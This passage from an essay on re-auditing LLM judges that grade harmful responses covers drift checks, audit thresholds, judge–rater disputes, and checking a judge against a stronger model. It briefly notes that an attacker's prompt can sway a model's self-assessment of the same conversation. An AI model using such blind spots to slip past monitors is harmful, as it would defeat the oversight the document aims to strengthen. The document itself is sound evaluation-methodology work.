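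Kleinkop and colleagues also tried revising the prompt only when the average error on recent items passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.4 points over the last 20 items, the rubric method's overall error was 0.47, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule. A second method's error fell from 0.59 to 0.49. Reacting quickly required more revisions, which raised the cost. With a threshold of 0.6 over 50 items, the rubric method's error was 0.56, slightly worse than on the fixed schedule.

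Using more tokens (the word fragments by which providers measure usage) for each revision did not always help. For the Gemma judge, one method used about 18.7 million tokens to reach an average error of 0.50, while a larger version used about 26.3 million and did no better.

The main obstacle to using these results is that the program received a correct human rating immediately after every item, which an evaluator who has handed grading to a judge would not have. If people label 300 of every 10,000 responses, a window of 20 labels covers about 670 responses and may not include any harmful response that the judge missed. A trigger based on average error would also be a poor choice for rare harms, because errors on harmless responses would dominate the average. Evaluators can use separate triggers for false flags and misses, and revise the prompt only after reading the errors.

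Every revision also creates a new judge. The evaluator has to test it on items that did not guide the revision, record a new baseline on the anchors, and grade some old responses again. Without the regrading, the evaluator can't tell whether a change in the harm rate came from the new prompt or from the model being tested.

### Combining the checks

Anchors and fresh human labels cannot show whether raters have changed their standard. To check this, the evaluator has raters relabel some old items, mixed with new ones so that they cannot tell which are which. Suppose the old items include 200 harmful and 200 harmless responses, and each label is a majority vote of three raters with the error rates in the earlier example. About 14 of the 400 labels will then change by chance, even if the standard is the same. More changes than that, or changes concentrated in one type of harm, suggest that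 raters now interpret the policy differently. The evaluator should also check whether the membership of the rater group has changed, since new raters may apply the same policy differently.

The table shows the likely cause for each combination of results. "Worse" means the judge agrees less with people on fresh responses than it did during validation.

| Judge on anchors | Judge against fresh human labels | Old items relabelled by people | Likely cause | Response |
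|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | No drift found, so a change in the harm rate is probably real | Investigate the model under evaluation |
| Changed | Worse | Same | The judge changed | Restore the old version or prompt, or validate the new judge, and regrade affected responses |
| Changed | Same | Same | The judge changed on types of response that are now rare, or the fresh sample is too small | Find out what changed, and label more responses of the affected types |
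| Same | Worse | Same | New kinds of responses that the judge grades badly | Return those responses to human raters, revise the prompt, and add examples to the anchors |
| Same | Worse | Changed | The human standard changed | Choose the intended standard, then rewrite the rubric and relabel the anchors or retrain the raters |
| Same | Same | Changed | The standard changed on types of response that are now rare, or the raters changed | Check the rater group and repeat the relabelling |
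| Changed | Same | Changed | The judge and the raters both adopted a new policy | Confirm that this was intended, relabel the anchors, and start a new series of results |
| Changed | Worse | Changed | The judge and the human standard both changed | Restore the judge first, then settle the standard and repeat the checks |

"Same" means only that the check found no change, so the evaluator needs to know how large a change it could have missed.

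The checks also take different amounts of work, which affects how often evaluators can run them. The judge can grade the anchors before every batch, people can label fresh responses every week, and relabelling old items can wait until the policy changes, a new group of raters starts or agreement drops without explanation. If evaluators record the date of each successful anchor check, then after a change to the judge they need to regrade only the responses graded since the last successful check.

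## Re-auditing the judge and going back to human raters

Meta runs business agents, which are chatbots that answer customers on behalf of merchants. A panel of model judges had graded their conversations for more than a year before anyone compared its verdicts with audited human labels from live traffic. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) reports that the panel could not detect when an agent had failed at something it was able to do. Its Youden's J for these failures was −0.022, and random verdicts would give 0. The figures for the panel's separate components had all looked acceptable, and the people working alongside it had been correcting for its mistakes.

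An anchor set might not have revealed this failure, because it detects changes in a judge and this panel may have been poor from the start. Evaluators can find such a failure only by re-auditing the judge against new human labels.

### Calendar audits and triggers

Some audits should be scheduled at regular intervals, because evaluators may not notice the event that makes a judge fail. With quarterly audits, a failure that starts at a random time lasts about six weeks on average before the next audit. Evaluators who cannot accept wrong figures for that long need to audit more often, and they should also audit any metric that informs a release decision shortly before the decision.

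Known changes should trigger an audit immediately. Luo and Gao recommend measuring J again after any change to the product, the traffic, the guidelines, the process behind the reference labels, the judge's prompt or the underlying model. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes one such change at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. A vendor upgraded a judge model, and the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a single day. Staff had to investigate to confirm that only the judge had changed.

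| Trigger | What people label | Until the result is in |
|---|---|---|
| New judge version, prompt or settings | A full audit sample, which the old and new judges both grade | Keep the old judge, or use human labels if the provider has retired it |
| New model family, attack or language | Responses from that group | Publish the group's rate from human labels |
| Changed policy | Old and new responses, under the new policy | Return the affected types of harm to human raters |
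| Drift alarm | Responses of the types where agreement fell, plus a random sample | Mark new figures as provisional |

### A plan with thresholds fixed in advance

For the judge in the running example, a quarterly audit might use random samples of 2,000 responses the judge cleared and 300 it flagged. The cleared sample should include about 11 harmful ones that the judge missed if its sensitivity is still 90%, and about 22 if sensitivity has fallen to 80%. The 300 flagged responses are enough to estimate specificity to within about half a percentage point.

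| Result | Harmful responses among the 2,000 cleared | Estimated specificity | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 16 or fewer | At least 94% | The judge stays in use until the next audit |
| Watch | 17 to 25 | 92% to 94% | The judge stays in use, but people label a fresh sample within a month |
| Suspend | 26 or more | Below 92% | Human raters take over |

The worse of the two measures decides the result, and two "watch" results in a row count as "suspend". At the current harm rate, 17 misses imply an estimated sensitivity of about 85%, and 26 imply about 76%. The next table shows how often a judge would fall into each category by chance, based on misses alone.

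| True sensitivity | Pass | Watch | Suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94% | 6% | Under 0.1% |
| 80% | 12% | 66% | 22% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 10% | 90% |

A single audit would have only about a 20% chance of suspending a judge that had fallen to 80%. The rule about two "watch" results raises that chance to about 83% within two audits, while an unchanged judge would have only a 0.3% chance of suspension.

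The evaluator has to recalculate the counts when the harm rate changes. If only 1% of responses were harmful, a judge that missed half of them would leave about 11 harmful responses in the sample of 2,000 and would pass the audit.

Each cleared response needs one rating, and two more if the first rater calls it harmful. If raters wrongly flag 5% of harmless responses, about 20 of the 2,000 would get a majority for "harmful", but only about half of those would be real misses. An expert therefore has to check each of these 20, or an unchanged judge would usually fail. The audit takes about 3,100 ratings, which would cost around $1,150 at the price Souly and colleagues paid, plus the expert's time. As before, the raters should not see the judge's verdicts, and they should not include anyone who wrote the judge's prompt.

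Fixed thresholds leave little room for argument about whether to suspend the judge, but somebody still has to enforce them. A team whose product launch depends on a low harm rate has a reason to keep a lenient judge, so someone outside that team should have the power to suspend and reinstate it. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the outside organisations that assess its models should likewise hold no equity in the company, and they need expertise in how evaluations go wrong.

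A suspended judge should return to use only after it passes the original test again, with the original margins, on responses that nobody used to repair it. The evaluator also has to recheck the figures published since the judge last passed. Figures that were already corrected with fresh human labels may still be sound, though less precise than the evaluator expected.

### When the judge and the raters disagree

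A re-audit can also reveal that the raters are wrong. Meta's process allows for this:

1. The judge and a human reviewer label each sampled conversation independently.
2. If they agree, their label is final.
3. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, then decides.
4. Top annotators check a sample of these decisions, and experts can overrule them.

Meta then corrects the rater, rewrites the guideline or improves the judge, depending on the cause of the disagreement. In one investigation, human raters had caught only 24% of the conversations that failed because the merchant had not supplied the necessary information. The figure later rose to 81%. An audit that treated the first human label as correct would have attributed many of those labeling errors to the judge.

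The judge improved too. The table shows its J in successive audits.

| Audit | Failures the agent could have avoided | Missing business information |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Last | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Human comparison at the last audit | 0.61 | 0.55 |

For one agent, people and the judge together correctly decided whether the customer's task was complete 82% of the time, compared with 76% for the judge alone and 68% for people alone. For another agent, the figures were 82%, 75% and 75%. Luo and Gao give no confidence intervals, and guidelines, training and judge versions all changed during the study, so it is unclear which change helped. The task was customer service, where some errors are easy to check against a merchant's records, whereas harm is often less clear-cut.

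The process also misses any error that the judge and the first reviewer share. In the running example, suppose the first reviewer has the same error rates as the judge. If the two err independently, they will disagree on about 990 of the 10,000 responses and agree on the wrong label for about 29. If they share half their errors, they will agree on the wrong label for about 260. Evaluators should therefore also send the stronger reviewer a random sample of the responses on which the two agree.

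The judge's reasoning might also sway the reviewer who settles disputes. Luo and Gao hide the judge's output from the first reviewer to avoid anchoring, but the reviewer who settles the dispute sees the judge's argument and only a label from the first reviewer. Suppose this second reviewer would otherwise always be right, but accepts the judge's verdict in a fifth of the disputes where the judge is wrong. If the judge and the first reviewer err independently, the final labels would put the judge's sensitivity at 94% and its precision at 61%, compared with true values of 90% and 49%. Without the judge's influence, the estimates would be 91% and 51%.

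The judge's reasoning may point to a dangerous detail that the first rater overlooked, and a reviewer who never sees the reasoning could miss it too. The reviewer can instead record one verdict before reading the reasoning and another afterwards. Evaluators can also measure how the reasoning affects verdicts by hiding it in a random half of the disputes. If reviewers side with the judge in 60% of 200 disputes with the reasoning and 45% of 200 without it, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.003). Experts who have not seen the reasoning would then have to label the disputes to show whether it informed or misled the reviewers.

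### Renewing the labelled sets

Labelled items become less useful over time. A pinned judge cannot learn them, but the model that replaces it may have trained on any that the evaluator published. If someone revises the prompt after reading the judge's mistakes on a test set, that set becomes tuning data. Responses collected a year ago may also barely resemble those of current models.

Each quarterly audit produces new labels, so the evaluator can test on the newest batch, move the previous one to the tuning set and retire the oldest. The anchors stay fixed because they serve a different purpose. Luo and Gao similarly keep a static set of expert labels for testing new judge versions and a second set that they renew from audits.

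A renewed set should include undisputed responses as well as disputed ones. In the example with independent errors, the judge would be right on half of the disputed responses but on 94.75% of all responses. Testing it only on old disputes would make it look far worse than it is and make comparisons with earlier sets meaningless. The evaluator should record how each item entered the set and weight the results accordingly.

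If the judge does better on old items than on new ones, the old items may have leaked or the new responses may be harder to grade. The evaluator can tell which by having the older model answer new requests and asking people to label the answers. If the judge does well on these answers, the newer model's responses are probably harder to grade. If it does badly, leakage is more likely, provided that the new requests are no harder than the old ones.

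A set can also become too easy. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that a test with a 100% pass rate can still detect a decline but can't measure improvement. The same applies when a judge gets every item right, so evaluators need new, difficult items to compare it with a possible replacement.

### MagicSchool's false alarms

MagicSchool recalibrated its judges because false flags were overwhelming the analysts who read them. Each of its 21 "evaluators" was a judge with a rubric for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis, praising work too much or cutting a response short. Rohlfs and colleagues reworded most of the rubrics so that only clear failures counted, and chose a judge model for each evaluator. For 16 of the evaluators, they also ran the judge three to five times and flagged a response only if it failed every time.

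They compared the old and new versions on 2,482 synthetic cases, each of which all 21 evaluators graded.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags confirmed as real failures | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Severe synthetic failures caught, by evaluator | 73% to 100% | 100% |

False flags fell by 99%, a large practical gain even if the exact figures are uncertain. But 30 of the 43 confirmed failures were truncated or malformed responses. The other 19 evaluators raised 58 flags, of which only 13 (22%) were right, so the overall precision is a poor measure of the judges that check student safety.

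The increase in real failures found, from 24 to 43, is less certain. Rohlfs and colleagues used fixed rules and human review to check the old flags, but had people check all the new ones. If 1% of the old flags they dismissed as false were real failures, the old version found about 64, more than the new one. They also reported results on the same cases they had used to choose the new settings.

The bigger uncertainty for safety grading is how many failures the evaluators miss. To check that the stricter rules had not hidden serious problems, the team wrote or generated 570 severe failures, had people review them and dropped the borderline ones. The new versions caught all 570. However, each evaluator had only 12 to 79 of these cases, and a perfect result on 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not cover moderate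 or borderline failures.

Counting a response as a failure only when every run flags it is most likely to miss subtle failures. If one run flags a blatant failure 99.9% of the time and a subtle one 80% of the time, five independent runs will all flag the blatant failure 99.5% of the time but the subtle one only 33% of the time. Real runs tend to repeat the same verdict, so the rule probably misses fewer subtle failures than this. MagicSchool keeps a separate record of cases where the runs disagree, and a re-audit could have people label a sample of those along with responses that passed on the first run.

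The new wording also changed what counts as a failure, because six rubrics now require the problem to dominate the response. That rule may work for excessive praise, but it would be a bad one for dangerous instructions, which can fit in one sentence. MagicSchool did not apply the rule to the four evaluators it considers critical.

### Checking a judge against a stronger model

Human labels are the main cost of a re-audit, so evaluators may want to check the judge against a stronger model instead. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for a method that Anthropic uses to find misuse. After each response, an added instruction has Claude assess whether the conversation is potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger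 model-based classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

These percentages measure agreement with another model, and the true sensitivity could be quite different. Suppose the stronger classifier is the judge in the running example, which flags 925 responses, 450 of them harmful. A second judge that flagged 78% of those 925 would flag about 722, including anywhere from 247 to all 450 of the harmful ones. It would also flag about 91 of the responses that the first judge cleared, including anywhere from none to all 50 of the harmful responses that the first judge missed. The second judge's true sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 49% to 100%.

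Longer chains of models lose more information. If the second judge's verdicts depend on the truth only through the first judge's verdicts, the two values of J multiply. The first judge has a J of 0.85 against people and the second has a J of 0.78 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.77 against the first, so the second has a J of 0.85 × 0.77 = 0.65 against people. A third judge that agreed with the second at the same rates would have a J of about 0.50 against people. Its J against the second judge would still be 0.77, so comparing each judge only with the previous one would not show the accumulated loss.

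The problem is harder to see when both models misjudge the same response, because the shared mistake counts as agreement. O'Shei (2026) raises this concern about self-assessment in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*. A prompt that has persuaded a model to cooperate with an attacker may also affect that model's review of the conversation, while a separate classifier is at least isolated from it.

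A second model is more useful for finding cases that people should read. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed, which is valuable whatever its exact sensitivity. MagicSchool had a second model re-examine 140,000 failures from 2.5 million evaluations, and the model did not confirm 94% of them. The later audit of synthetic cases also found that nearly all the old flags were false, so the second model had identified a real problem. But it re-examined only failures, so it could not have found any that the first judges missed.

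Between audits, evaluators can use a stronger model to choose responses for review. During an audit, people should label the current judge's responses directly, so that errors do not build up from one model to the next.

### Keeping enough raters

A plan to suspend the judge works only if human raters are ready to replace it. They can label a random sample rather than every response. If 5% of 1,000 sampled responses are harmful, the 95% interval is about 3.6% to 6.4%, and three ratings for each response would cost about $1,100. A sample this size is enough to keep publishing an overall rate, but not to compare many small groups or find every harmful response.

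Raters also need regular practice and testing. Meta mixes items with known labels into its reviewers' ordinary work without telling them, and tests reviewers every two weeks. The results led it to reassign reviewers more than 70 times. If an evaluator dismissed its raters and hired new ones after an alarm, it would have to train them first, and it would not know whether disagreements came from the judge or from the new raters' reading of the policy.

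Raters can also lose their independence. Late in Meta's study, reviewers' labels began to match the audit labels on every measure. Luo and Gao treat the reviewers' accuracy after that point as unmeasurable rather than perfect. Two independent groups would probably disagree occasionally, so complete agreement is a reason to check whether one group has been following the other.

For some judgements, models are not yet good enough to replace human raters. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 matched the human label on 60% of their comparisons of safety research proposals, well below the estimated 77% for human researchers. No independent test can settle which proposal is better, so researchers' opinions must remain the reference.

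### What official and laboratory guidance requires

Official guidance covers the initial validation of a judge in more detail than re-auditing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released an initial draft of its guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It does not appear to have issued a final version. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, describes voluntary practices in three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. No part is devoted to maintaining a judge afterwards.

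*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. Nine countries and the European Union issued it in July 2026. It tells evaluators to validate a judge against human judgements on a representative sample, check it for bias and calibration, keep its logs, and record the version of the evaluation, the settings and the provider. It also suggests using several judges and prediction-powered inference.

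The Network mentions only "periodic human review" for later checks, with no interval, triggers or sample size. It advises using the same graders for every comparison, but gives no procedure for replacing a grader that a provider retires. Its guidance mainly covers capability tests and excludes adversarial tests of safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave, even though these produce many of the safety metrics that judges now grade.

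Guidance from laboratories is also uneven. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it, and organises its advice around designing, running and reporting evaluations. Anthropic's earlier guide to evaluating agents says more about upkeep, recommending that teams calibrate model graders closely against experts, read a sample of transcripts every week and give each set of tests a clear owner. But it says human review is needed "only occasionally" once the system is robust, without defining how often that is or what should prompt an extra review. Meta's panel, whose components had looked acceptable for a year, shows why evaluators need a set date for the next review and a threshold that triggers an extra one.

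Evaluators can easily publish the latest audit result in a note next to the metric. For the running example, the note might give the judge's exact version, the audit date, the 13 misses people found when they labelled 2,000 cleared responses, and the resulting sensitivity estimate of 88% (95% interval roughly 82% to 93%). It should also give the estimated specificity, who supplied the labels, the threshold for suspension, any change to the judge since the audit, and the date of the next audit. If the judge has changed, readers will then know to treat the newest figures as provisional.
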